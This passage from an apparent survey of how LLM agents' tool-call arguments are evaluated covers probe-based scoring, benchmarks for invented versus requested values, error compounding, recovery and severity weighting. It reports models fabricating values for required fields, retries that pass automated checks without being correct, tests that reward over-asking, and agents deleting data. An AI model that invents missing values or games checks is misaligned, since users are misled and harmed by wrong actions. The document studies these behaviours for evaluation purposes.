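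The probe had an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.914 for the usual alternative, the probability that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. If one correct and one wrong value are picked at random, the probe therefore ranks them in the wrong order about 1.4% of the time, compared with about 8.6% for token probability.

A probe can have a high AUC and still be unable to choose between two values for the same argument. If two versions of the dentist call are identical up to the start time, the model's hidden state at that point is also identical, so the probe gives 14:00 and 15:00 the same score. It can separate the two calls only through later arguments, where the hidden state reflects the time already written. The AUC compares values across different arguments and tasks, so some of the 0.986 may come from recognizing which arguments are hard.

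The probe also learns from the reference answers, so if a reference requires one order for a list of metrics, the probe learns to treat other orders as errors.

### Using the probe for training and reranking

Because reference calls are expensive, Yu and colleagues use the probe to turn unlabelled requests into training data:

1. Fine-tune a model on a small set of requests with reference calls.
2. Train the probe on the same set.
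3. Have the fine-tuned model write several calls for each unlabelled request.
4. Average the probe's scores over each call's arguments, and keep the best call if it passes a threshold, typically 0.9 or 0.95.
5. Fine-tune the original model again on the reference calls and the calls that passed.

They compared this with other ways of choosing the model's own answers, using five open models and seven benchmarks.

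| Training data | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| None | 19.7% |
| Reference calls only | 51.6% |
| Plus all of the model's own answers | 53.9% |
| Plus answers chosen by majority vote | 48.9% |
| Plus answers chosen by token probability | 44.2% |
| Plus answers chosen by the probe | 59.6% |

The paper's main gain, from 19.7% to 59.6%, comes mostly from ordinary fine-tuning, because the untrained models often couldn't write a well-formed set of arguments. The probe's method scored 8.0 points higher than training on reference calls alone, and it beat that baseline for every combination of model and benchmark. But most of the scores come from a single training run. When the researchers trained one version of Qwen3-8B with three random seeds, its ParamBench score ranged from 26% to 34%.

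The probe can also help after training, by reranking. The model writes one call in the usual way and samples twelve alternatives, and the probe scores all of them. Depending on the benchmark, the system then picks a whole call, combines the best-scoring values from several calls, or removes arguments that look doubtful. In the main reranking tests, on ParamBench and ComplexFuncBench, exact match rose by an average of 4.6 points for models already trained with the probe. Nearly all of the improvement was on ParamBench. On BFCL, reranking lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 76.4% to 75.5%.

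With both probe methods, Qwen3-8B reached 33.1% on ParamBench, slightly below all four large models, and 38.8% on NESTFUL, above three of them. On BFCL it beat the best large model by more than 11 points. It had trained on data from each benchmark, while the large models saw three examples, so it had a much better chance to learn each benchmark's conventions. Fine-tuning on reference calls alone solved none of the 52 hardest ParamBench test instances (L5), and adding both probe methods raised that to about 12%.

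The probe's accuracy depends heavily on the data it was trained on. Its AUC was still 0.982 when the researchers applied it to the model's next training checkpoint, but it dropped to 0.770 for Qwen3-8B and 0.711 for Llama 3.1 8B when they applied it to NESTFUL. They therefore train a new probe for each domain, which requires reference calls from that domain.

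## Values the user never supplied

Sometimes the right value isn't anywhere in the conversation. Suppose the user asks for the 30-minute dentist appointment at Hill Street Clinic on 9 March 2027 but doesn't give a time. The schema requires `start`, so the model needs a time to write a valid call. It can ask the user, use a documented default, infer the value from other information, or invent one.

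For this request, the model should ask for the start time, because `create_event` has no default and nothing the user wrote suggests a particular time. Using a default would be fine if the schema had one and the user had no reason to want something else. The model would be right to infer the time if an earlier tool output contained the clinic's confirmation. It would also be right to infer the ticker symbol "AAPL" when a user wants Apple's share price, because the company's name identifies the symbol and asking would only waste time.

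Making up a value is fine when many values would do, as with the event's title or the wording of an email. But the start time has only one right value, so a model that guesses 10:00 will probably make the user miss the appointment.

### Why precision and recall favour invention

Ordinary argument scores handle this case badly because a clarifying question contains no arguments to score. An evaluator who creates the test by deleting the time from the original request might keep the old reference call or change the reference to "no call". The table scores three responses against each reference, assuming the model gets every other argument right.

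| Response | Required-parameter recall | F1 on names, old reference | F1 on names, "no call" reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the time | 0/2 | 0 | 0/0 |
| Invents 10:00 | 2/2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Calls without `start` | 1/2 | 0.86 | 0 |

With the old reference, the call with the invented time gets a perfect score on argument names, while the question gets no credit. Required-parameter recall gives credit for invented values whatever the reference is, because it checks only that the parameter name is present. Scoring against the "no call" reference penalizes invented values, but a helpful question gets the same undefined score as a reply that ignores the request.

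Counting missing arguments doesn't help much either, because models rarely leave one out. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh tested models on deliberately incomplete requests and found omitted parameters in fewer than 0.2% of runs.

### RGFC's staged scores

Garimella and colleagues try to detect invented values without a reference call. Their evaluator, part of RGFC, checks each call in three stages and stops at the first failure:

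1. The tool's name must be on the list that the model received.
2. The call must contain every required parameter and no undefined ones.
3. The user's request must support the values.

The third stage uses a value hallucination rate, which scores each argument separately. A value scores 0 if it appears in the request. Text that doesn't appear scores 1 minus its similarity to the closest stretch of the request. A number that doesn't appear scores 1 if the request contains other numbers. The evaluator excludes everything else, such as true/false values, or numbers when the request has none. To pass, a call needs a total of 0. (The published formula divides a similarity of up to 100 by 1,000, which is probably a slip for 100.)

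Garimella and colleagues intend this exclusion to cover inferred ticker symbols, but the formula never excludes text. As a result, "AAPL" counts as at least partly hallucinated if the user wrote only "Apple".

The researchers acknowledge that paraphrases cause similar problems. If the user asks for "half an hour" on 9 March 2027, a duration of 30 scores 1, the same as a made-up 45, because the request contains other numbers. Even the correct call for the original, complete request fails, because the user never typed "2027-03-09T14:00".

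The rate handles some lucky guesses better than a comparison with the old reference does. If the user gives no time and the model guesses 14:00, the rate counts the value as unsupported even if the appointment is at 14:00, whereas the comparison would give the guess full credit. However, a guessed number can accidentally match an unrelated number the user gave. If the user leaves out the duration but gives the clinic's address as 30 Hill Street, a guess of 30 minutes is not counted as unsupported and scores 0.

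One RGFC test item rewards a lucky guess. The user asks for a random password but doesn't give a length, which the tool requires. The reference call sets the length to 12. Because the request contains no numbers, any length passes the third stage, but only 12 matches the reference. A model that asks for the length fails the first stage because its reply doesn't name a tool.

The dentist request without a time has the same problem, but worse. Asking the user for the time fails the first stage, leaving out `start` fails the second, and inventing a time fails the third. Under the published formulas, a call that sets `start` to "Hill Street Clinic" could pass, because those words are in the request and no stage checks that the value is a time.

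### What RGFC found

Garimella and colleagues tested six small models, each with about 3 to 4 billion parameters, on requests from three datasets. They varied the number of available tools from 5 to 3,000. The table shows results for models that had one attempt at each request.

| Dataset | Passed all stages, up to 50 tools | Passed all stages, 100 or more tools | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
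| BFCL | 63% | 9% | 66% | 56% | 50% |
| Glaive | 65% | 24% | 64% | 53% | 53% |
| Tool-Call-Data | 65% | 13% | 67% | 48% | 61% |

The last three columns are averages over models and tool-list sizes, so multiplying them doesn't give the overall pass rate. The main finding is that longer tool lists make small models much less reliable. The results are less informative about invented values, because the paper doesn't report the hallucination rate or required-parameter recall separately, and a value that fails at stage three may be a correct paraphrase.

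In another test, a model that failed was told "No" and could try again, up to 15 times. The average pass rate rose from 44% to 59%, but F1 against the reference calls rose only from 51% to 54%. Many retries evidently passed the checks without producing the right call.

### HammerBench and When2Call

Two older benchmarks withhold information on purpose. The models tested date from 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the designs are still useful.

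*HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) simulates a phone assistant with 1,063 tools. Under the prompt's rules, the model must write an empty string for any missing value instead of asking for it. A separate program can then find the blanks and ask the user about them. For the dentist request, the right output would include `"start": ""`.

HammerBench's parameter hallucination rate measures incorrect parameter names, and its parameter missing rate measures absent ones. The published examples suggest that filling in a parameter that should be blank also counts as a hallucination. In one, the assistant asks for a passenger's name and ID number, the user gives only the name Bob, and the model fills in the ID as "123456789".

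Models hallucinated more when they had less information. The table compares the start of a conversation, when the user has given few details, with the end, when the user has given them all.

| Model | Hallucination rate, start | Hallucination rate, end | Missing rate, start | Missing rate, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 6.6% | 3.4% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.6% | 7.0% | 2.4% | 8.0% |
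| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8% | 15.2% | 1.6% | 22.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 52.5% | 18.1% | 2.9% | 7.0% |

The missing rate rises partly because there are more values to leave out by the end. Both rates concern argument names, so a wrong value under a correct name belongs to a third category.

Having a program ask the user for missing values seems to work well. Wang and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B to ask its own questions and another to write calls with blanks for the program to ask about. In 100 conversations, the first version completed 68% of tasks and the second completed 84%.

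When2Call, the multiple-choice test by Ross and colleagues, measures whether a model asks the user for a missing value. It has 1,062 requests that lack a required value, 1,295 that are complete, and 1,295 that no available tool can answer. The percentages below come from the paper's counts of each model's choices.

| Model | Value missing: asked | Value missing: called anyway | Complete request: asked | Complete request: called |
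|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4% | 95% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64% | 34% | 13% | 86% |
| xLAM 7B | 60% | 31% | 30% | 58% |
| Minitron 8B, ordinary tool training | 27% | 69% | 2% | 97% |
| Minitron 8B, also trained on When2Call examples | 71% | 27% | 10% | 88% |
| Minitron 8B, trained on When2Call preferences | 64% | 24% | 11% | 77% |

Llama almost always called the tool, so it did very well on complete requests and very badly on incomplete ones. When a value was missing, xLAM responded with a question about as often as Qwen, but it produced more than twice as many needless questions.

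Training on When2Call made Minitron ask more often in both situations. Ross and colleagues prefer the version in the last row, which was trained on pairs of better and worse responses, because it kept its accuracy on BFCL. However, it called the tool less often than the other two versions on When2Call's complete requests. The multiple-choice format may partly explain this. When a language model classified Minitron's free-form answers instead, this version's overall F1 was 66.1, up from 52.4.

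### BFCL's missing-parameter category

BFCL's multi-turn conversations include a category in which the user leaves out a required value and supplies it later. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one item in which the user asks to add a company's stock to a watchlist but doesn't name the company. The reference answer for that turn contains no tool calls. One model filled in Apple's ticker, AAPL. When the user then named Zeta Corp, the model added ZETA but left AAPL on the list.

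According to Ross and colleagues, BFCL checks only whether the model makes a call in such cases, not what it does instead. A clear question about the company therefore scores no higher than an irrelevant reply.

*Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) rescored this category, and a similar one in which a tool is withheld, by whether models acted or held back at the right time. The table shows results for 107 pairs of items that test for a missing value.

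| Model | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.8% |
| gemma-4-31B | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78.5% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 77.6% |
| gemma-4-E4B | 70.1% |

The top six models are within five points of each other, so their order could easily change with a different set of items. Across both categories, the rank correlation between the models' scores on these decisions and their official scores was −0.11. Seven models are too few to measure a correlation precisely, but there is no sign that models with higher official scores make better decisions about when to ask.

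A language model could also judge these conversations, but its verdict would depend on what its instructions count as support. The *UniACE* (2026) prompt for this BFCL category accepts questions, reasonable defaults and correct inferences, and rejects invented values and silent assumptions. The prompt in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) also allows common sense and flags only clear fabrications. *CAST* (2026) instructs its judge to accept only values that appear verbatim in the permitted sources and to reject all others, even "obvious" ones. Taken literally, that rule excludes the dentist call's correct start time because the user wrote the date in a different format.

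### How often newer models invent or ask

Models differed widely in the 2026 *SilentProbe* experiments. Li and colleagues gave them a search tool with 20 parameters, including some whose values no model could know. One of these was a pagination cursor, a code that the service issues to mark a place in a list of results. Two models filled in at least one such parameter in every call (58 of 58 and 67 of 67), while five others never did so in 72 calls. One model put an asterisk in every parameter, apparently as a wildcard, although the schema doesn't mention wildcards.

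Marking a field as required can lead a model to make up a value for it. *PhantomFill* (2026) gave 13 models engagement counts without the text of any replies, and measured how often they made up the missing material. GPT-5.5 did so in 2% of trials when it answered in prose, and never when it answered in a JSON format that let it leave the gap. When the JSON format made the fields required, GPT-5.5 and nine other models made up content in every trial.

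Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 often refused to fill in the required fields, so they invented content in only 0% and 13% of trials, respectively. Giving models an alternative to inventing content didn't help all of them, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 used invented content in 90% of trials either way. These trials tested structured answers rather than tool calls, but a tool schema with a required `start` field puts a model in a similar position. Allowing `null` would let the model avoid inventing a time, as long as the calendar program then asks the user for it.

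Newer models also differ in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for asking the user questions and ran each on 100 sessions of office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Asking more often isn't always better, since the benchmark the tasks came from includes some that an agent can complete without the missing information.

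The most recent models in these studies seldom ask users questions either. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. On information tasks, where the users tended to leave requirements unstated, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%.

Across all the models, only 24% of the 609 questions concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated and 23% concerned neither. Some of the questions about details already stated may have been useful confirmations before an action. The simulated users' answers contradicted the task 9% of the time, so even a good question could get a wrong answer.

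### Weighing invented values against needless questions

Asking the user for a missing value takes their time, but a wrong value can cause a missed appointment. If p is the chance that the model's best guess is right, the model should ask when (1 − p) × the harm from a wrong value is greater than the inconvenience of a question. If a wrong appointment time is as bad as 20 needless questions, the model should ask unless it is at least 95% sure of the time. A wrong event title does little harm, so the model can just choose one.

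Which model is better therefore depends on how much harm an invented value does compared with a needless question, and on how often users leave out needed values. In When2Call, for example, Llama 3.1 70B invented more values than Qwen 2.5 72B but asked fewer needless questions. The table is based on their rates from that test. Every invented value counts as wrong, and other errors are left out.

| Share of requests missing a value | Qwen is the better choice if an invented value costs more than |
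|---|---|
| 45% (as in When2Call) | a quarter of a needless question |
| 5% | 4 needless questions |
| 1% | 20 needless questions |

A test with many incomplete requests therefore favours cautious models more than everyday use would if most users give complete requests.

A test that scores only one kind of mistake is easy to game. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) rates clarifying questions on a five-point scale, but only in scenarios with withheld information, so a model that also questioned every complete request would lose no points. A test with only complete requests wouldn't penalize a model that always invents missing values instead of asking for them.

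Models may ask the user too many questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompting alone led models either to ask about every query or to ask questions too vague to recover the missing information. They tested question answering, not tool calls. On phone tasks, *iPrefBench* (2026) found that adding a clarification phase raised recall and task success but lowered precision, because agents also asked more unnecessary questions. The agents could have inferred some of the missing details from the user's history.

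Reporting error rates on both vague and complete requests shows whether an agent asks only when it needs to. *CLEAT* (2026), which uses general instructions, reports how often an agent asks about vague requests and how accurately it decides whether to ask across vague and complete ones. Its method scored 85.6% on the first measure and 83.95% on the second, but other methods with similar asking rates differed substantially in accuracy.

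A stricter test uses two versions of each request, one complete and one with a value removed, and gives credit only if the model calls the tool correctly in the first and asks for the missing value in the second. A model that always asks and a model that always calls the tool would then both score 0, instead of the 50% each would get from averaging the two versions.

Such pairs work only if the value can't be inferred from the shortened request. *StateAlign* (2026) uses a language model to remove values from requests and instructs it to delete every clue, including aliases, codes and identifying names. Removing "AAPL" but leaving "Apple" would test whether the model can infer the value rather than whether it asks for it. In the dentist request, removing "14:00" wouldn't be enough if the user had also written "two hours after my noon meeting".

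## What argument scores say about whether an agent will succeed

An agent may need dozens of tool calls to finish a task, so even a small error rate per call can matter. Suppose an agent gets 98% of its calls right and a task takes 20 calls. If errors are independent and any error ruins the task, the chance of success is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. To finish 95% of such tasks, the agent would have to get about 99.7% of its calls right. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that even an agent that gets 99% of its calls right has less than an even chance of making 69 calls without an error.

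The same arithmetic lowers exact-match scores when calls have more arguments. It assumes that errors are independent and that every error causes failure, but both assumptions are often false for real agents.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The number of runs affected depends on how errors cluster, as it does with the arguments in a single call. Over 100 runs of 20 calls each, a 2% error rate means 40 wrong calls, which could be spread across 40 runs or confined to two.

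Errors seem to cluster, partly because one mistake can cause the next. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested this with chains of up to eight calls, each of which used the previous call's output. On six-call tasks, Llama 3.1 8B got 57% of its calls right when it always continued from correct earlier calls, and 18% when it continued from its own.

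Much of that drop comes from the scoring. After a mistake, the reference values depended on tool outputs the model had never seen, so it had almost no chance of matching them. None of the 869 calls that followed a mistake matched the reference. The researchers rescored the same outputs, giving credit to any call that continued correctly from the value the model actually had. By that measure, an earlier mistake lowered accuracy by about 15% for Llama 3.1 8B and 32% for ALLaM 2 7B, with wide margins of error.

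These chains of errors all started with a wrong choice of tool, since the arguments only required copying a number. The tasks were also too easy for some larger models. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, made no errors in 298 steps.

Evidence from more realistic tasks is less precise. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examined failures on three agent benchmarks by hand and estimated that in 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, earlier errors appeared to lead to later ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the independence of errors as a useful starting assumption rather than an established law. It describes runs as tending either to go well or to derail badly.

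### Recovering from rejected calls

An agent can still succeed after getting an argument wrong if it repairs the error. In the 20-call example, repairing half of the errors would raise the success rate from 67% to 82%, and repairing nine in ten would raise it to 96%.

Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, measured recovery in 6,768 runs on BFCL's multi-turn conversations and two other benchmarks. A program checked whether each call was valid, meaning that it fit the schema, referred to things that existed and met the tool's other conditions. The overall success rate is then:

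success = q × s + (1 − q) × r

Here q is the share of runs with only valid calls, s is the success rate in those runs, and r is the success rate in runs with at least one invalid call. The table shows three very different combinations of these values, each from 200 runs. ToolSandbox is a benchmark in which simulated tools share a changing state.

| Agent and benchmark | Runs with only valid calls | Success after an invalid call | Overall success |
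|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick following a plan, BFCL | 10 | 138 of 190 | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 without a plan, BFCL | 139 | 0 of 61 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 following a checked plan, ToolSandbox | 187 | 2 of 13 | 63% |

Llama 4 Maverick made an invalid call in 95% of its runs but still completed most of the tasks. GPT-5.4 made far fewer invalid calls on BFCL but never recovered from one and had a lower success rate. When GPT-5.4 followed an unchecked plan on the same tasks, it succeeded in 88% of the 106 runs that contained an invalid call. Recovery therefore depends heavily on how the developer sets up the agent, and the share of valid calls alone predicts success poorly.

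In the last row, by contrast, nearly every run had only valid calls, yet by these figures about a third of those runs failed. On airline and retail tasks from τ³-bench, GPT-5.4 without a plan made only valid calls in 95% of runs but completed at most about half the tasks. Some of these failures may come from wrong values in valid calls, and others from skipped steps.

### Wrong values that raise no error

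When a tool rejects a call, it returns an error message. It returns none when a value is valid but wrong, like the 15:00 start in the dentist call, and agents are much worse at noticing these mistakes. In *ASIWorld* (2026), which places agents in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after many attempts. They did worse on tasks that required them to prepare or remember details without an error to prompt them.

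*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested recovery more directly, with agents that operate a computer. Each agent took over one of its own failed runs partway through, without a hint that anything was wrong. The two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, recovered in 22% to 24% of cases, although GPT-5.5 completed 85% of tasks when it started from the beginning. No model noticed the existing error more than 38% of the time. Because the agents had already failed these runs, the errors were probably unusually difficult. Most of them were bad decisions about what to do, not wrong arguments.

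*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) also concludes that long tasks fail more because agents don't notice their first error than because errors are frequent. The paper calls its evidence on recovery directional because the samples were small.

The two kinds of error therefore need separate counts. A combined argument score could rank an agent with a few silent errors above one with more errors that it can easily repair.

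### Hallucinated calls in coding agents

*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, a program that language models use to fix software bugs. It counts a tool call as hallucinated if the call relies on a condition that is false when the model makes it, such as a command to run a file that doesn't exist. Only 13% of the 9,595 hallucinated calls broke a tool's schema, so the definition covers much more than illegal arguments. It excludes calls that run as intended but do the wrong thing.

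The rates in the last two rows of the table are calculated from the published counts.

| | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 3,560 | 838 |
| Average calls per run | 30 | 16 |
| Runs with a hallucinated call | 46.6% | 32.3% |
| Hallucinated calls, share of all calls | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| Schema errors, share of all calls | 1.1% | 0.1% |

Failed runs were more likely to contain a hallucinated call, but they were also almost twice as long, which gave the model more chances to make one. The difference per call is fairly small. Schema errors were about ten times as common in failed runs, but they all came from 101 runs, averaging 12 each. This looks more like a few agents getting stuck than a general link between schema errors and failure.

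When the agent recovered from a hallucinated call, it typically needed three steps and about 22,000 tokens. In 30% of the cases the researchers traced, it never successfully retried the call.

These comparisons show only a correlation, since a difficult bug could cause both the bad calls and the failure. To test for cause, Shan and colleagues built a detector that lists the conditions a proposed call depends on and checks them before the call runs. On 2,508 labelled calls from failed runs, 94% of the calls it flagged were hallucinated (precision), and it flagged 72% of all hallucinated calls (recall). Its F1 was 0.82, compared with 0.60 for the best language-model judge. In a live test, immediate execution failures confirmed 46 of its 50 warnings.

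The researchers then replayed 79 runs up to a call the detector had flagged, and had the agent replace that call instead of running it. The agent used 12% fewer tokens and took 16% less time, but it solved 48 of the 79 tasks either way.

Since both versions began identically, this is good evidence that preventing the bad calls reduced costs. It also suggests that these calls rarely caused tasks to fail, although 79 tasks and one model are too few to rule out a modest effect. The result applies only to errors the detector can find, most of which would have raised an error message anyway. Preventing wrong values that raise no error could help much more.

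### Argument errors as tasks get harder

*AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 270 puzzles modelled on escape rooms. Each puzzle connects 5 to 25 tools and items, and the output of one tool is often the input to another. After a failed call, the agent is told which parameter values were right.

The table compares puzzles that have 5 tools and items with puzzles that have 20. The last column gives the success rate we would expect on the harder puzzles if each necessary call had the same independent chance of ruining the task as on the easier ones. This calculation uses the average minimum number of calls, which rises from about 9 to 37.

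| Model | Missing required parameters per puzzle, 5 → 20 | Success, 5 → 20 | Expected success at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0 → 0.3 | 90% → 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2 → 1.1 | 97% → 53% | 87% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.1 → 6.2 | 95% → 32% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0 → 0.5 | 88% → 18% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 3.1 → 10.9 | 57% → 20% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 0.2 → 13.4 | 70% → 5% | 24% |

The simple formula overestimates success for four of the six models, by 19 to 49 points, and underestimates it for the other two. A particular model's results on long tasks are therefore hard to predict from its results on short ones.

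Missing parameters don't explain the differences well either. MiniMax-M2 left out many more on harder puzzles, and its success rate fell sharply. But Gemini 3 Flash left out almost none, and its success rate still fell by 70 points. GPT-5 left out more parameters on harder puzzles mostly because its runs were longer. It made about 25 calls per easy puzzle and 120 per hard one, and its rate of missing parameters fell slightly, from about 12 to 9 per 100 calls.

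Guo and colleagues used a more informative measure, which was how often the arguments in later calls could be traced to the correct earlier outputs. On easy puzzles, most models scored between 77% and 90%. On puzzles with 20 tools and items, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48%, while weaker models fell below 20% and were mostly guessing. Guo and colleagues call this measure the strongest correlate of a high ranking.

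All of this evidence about errors is correlational. The researchers controlled the puzzles' difficulty, but they didn't separately change the models' argument errors to see whether that affected success.

### Why error counts can mislead across models

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 model configurations on 108 tasks in applications such as email, spreadsheets and online shops. The benchmark includes 604 tools in total, and agents typically needed about 20 turns per task. The paper counts calls to tools that don't exist separately from calls that raised an error when they ran. Wrong arguments can cause these execution errors, but so can missing files or records.

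How often a model made execution errors did not correlate significantly with how often it succeeded. Within most models, however, runs with tool-call errors succeeded less often than runs without them, and the difference was largest for GPT-5.

Both results can be true. A model that explores more may get more error messages and learn from them, which would weaken the correlation across models. Any one model probably makes more errors and fails more often on harder tasks. Neither comparison shows that the errors caused the failures. The models are from 2025, but a comparison of newer ones would have the same problem.

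### What models do after a tool fails

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the result of the model's first call in 199 short tasks with an error, such as a timeout or a server fault. The model passed if its next call was correct. The table shows three versions of the same 3-billion-parameter model, trained in different ways.

| Training | Correct, normal conditions | Correct after an error |
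|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 60% | 2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 64% | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning on disturbed tasks | 64% | 41% |

These models would score about the same on an ordinary test, but they respond very differently to an error. The disturbed training tasks contained typos, confusing tool names and similar problems, but no failed calls, so the improvement carried over to a problem not in the training data.

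The mix of errors also changed. Before training with the additional disturbances, the model failed 808 times, making a wrong call in 428 cases and no call in 380. Afterwards, it failed 702 times, with about 462 wrong calls and 240 omitted ones. A developer who looked only at wrong calls would have concluded that the model had got worse. Zhou and colleagues count wrong tool names and wrong parameters together, but they note that the model typically retried the same tool with slightly changed arguments, which is a mistake after a timeout if the original arguments were correct.

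The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so we know the errors caused the drop in accuracy. The test doesn't show how much such errors would affect a long task, and its scoring is debatable in some cases. If a service denies access, for example, telling the user may be better than trying again.

### Errors that count the same but do different harm

Argument scores also don't reflect the consequences of an error. Suppose a reference call has four arguments. If the model gets all four right but adds a needless one, F1 on name-value pairs is 0.89. If it instead gets one value wrong, F1 is 0.75, whichever value it is. Exact match is 0 in both cases. The following errors could therefore have nearly the same effect on a benchmark score.

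| Error | Likely consequence | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a formatting flag | the response is laid out differently | no need |
| Sending a contract to the wrong Ana | a stranger reads private information | no |
| Paying 5,000 instead of 500 | the user loses money, at least temporarily | perhaps, if the recipient cooperates |
| Permanently deleting the wrong folder | the files are gone | only from a backup |

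Errors in the same parameter can differ greatly in severity. A payment that is off by one cent is a nuisance, and an appointment booked for 14:05 instead of 14:00 does little harm. Giving each parameter a fixed weight would not capture these differences, although it would be better than treating a title and a recipient as equally important.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes severity in its evaluation of 15 models. A language model checks each task for violations of rules, such as a ban on destructive operations, and rates the worst violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1.0). To get the safety score, multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1.

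Even with these weights, the safety score can hide a severe failure. Over 100 tasks, an agent that commits four minor violations scores 0.99, and so does an agent that deletes one database. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would obscure rare but catastrophic failures.

The choice of weights can also affect comparisons between systems. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), a test of voice agents, gives an unsafe action a weight of 1.0, a missed duty 0.5 and an unnecessary precaution 0.2. When the researchers tried nine sets of weights, the number of systems that looked riskier than the baseline changed, while their unweighted findings held.

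Both papers weight whole tasks or choices of tool, not individual arguments. *CAREFUL-Bench* takes the simpler approach of marking certain functions as destructive. Developers could extend this to arguments by marking recipients, sums of money and deletion targets in their own tools and reporting errors in those arguments separately.

### Whether the agent succeeds every time

An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent is consistent. *The Tool Decathlon* ran every task three times. Claude Sonnet 4.5, its best model, succeeded in 38.6% of runs. It completed 51.9% of tasks at least once but only 20.4% all three times, so on about 34 of the 108 tasks it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

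If every task had the same 38.6% chance of success, the model would have completed about 6% of tasks three times in a row. The actual figure is higher because the model succeeded consistently on some tasks. An agent's reliability can therefore vary with the type of request.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) measured how tool failures affect consistency by making up to 60% of calls return an error or a delay. The share of tasks that agents completed at least once in three tries hardly changed, but the share they completed all three times dropped sharply. A test that counts only the best of several tries would have missed most of this drop. Because the researchers controlled the failure rate, this is also causal evidence that tool failures make agents less consistent.

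Rabanser and colleagues score consistency by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of successful runs, and averaging over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that books the dentist for 15:00 on every run scores 1 even if the user asked for another time, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

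### What to report beside an average

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated runs and separate figures for how often the agent makes errors, how severe they are and how well it recovers from them. It advises against combining these figures into one score and recommends setting minimum acceptable results before testing. A developer could apply this advice to an agent that fills in tool arguments.

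| Figure | Why it is useful |
|---|---|
| Argument errors by type, per call and per run | long runs contain more errors even if the rate per call stays the same |
| Wrong values in calls that ran | these raise no error message, so the agent is unlikely to repair them |
| Runs with a rejected call, and how many of them succeeded | a recovery rate of 50% means little if only two runs had a rejected call |
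| Tasks completed, by number of calls required | results on short tasks may not carry over to long ones |
| Tasks completed in every repeated run | users need the agent to work each time |
| Severe errors, listed individually | an average would hide them |

Counting wrong values in calls that ran requires a reference call or a check of the final state.

Severe errors are the hardest to measure because they should be rare. If an agent deletes nothing important in 100 independent test runs, its true rate of such deletions could still be as high as about 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without such a deletion. For actions that a user can't undo, asking for confirmation before the call runs may be more practical than trying to prove that the agent never gets an argument wrong.
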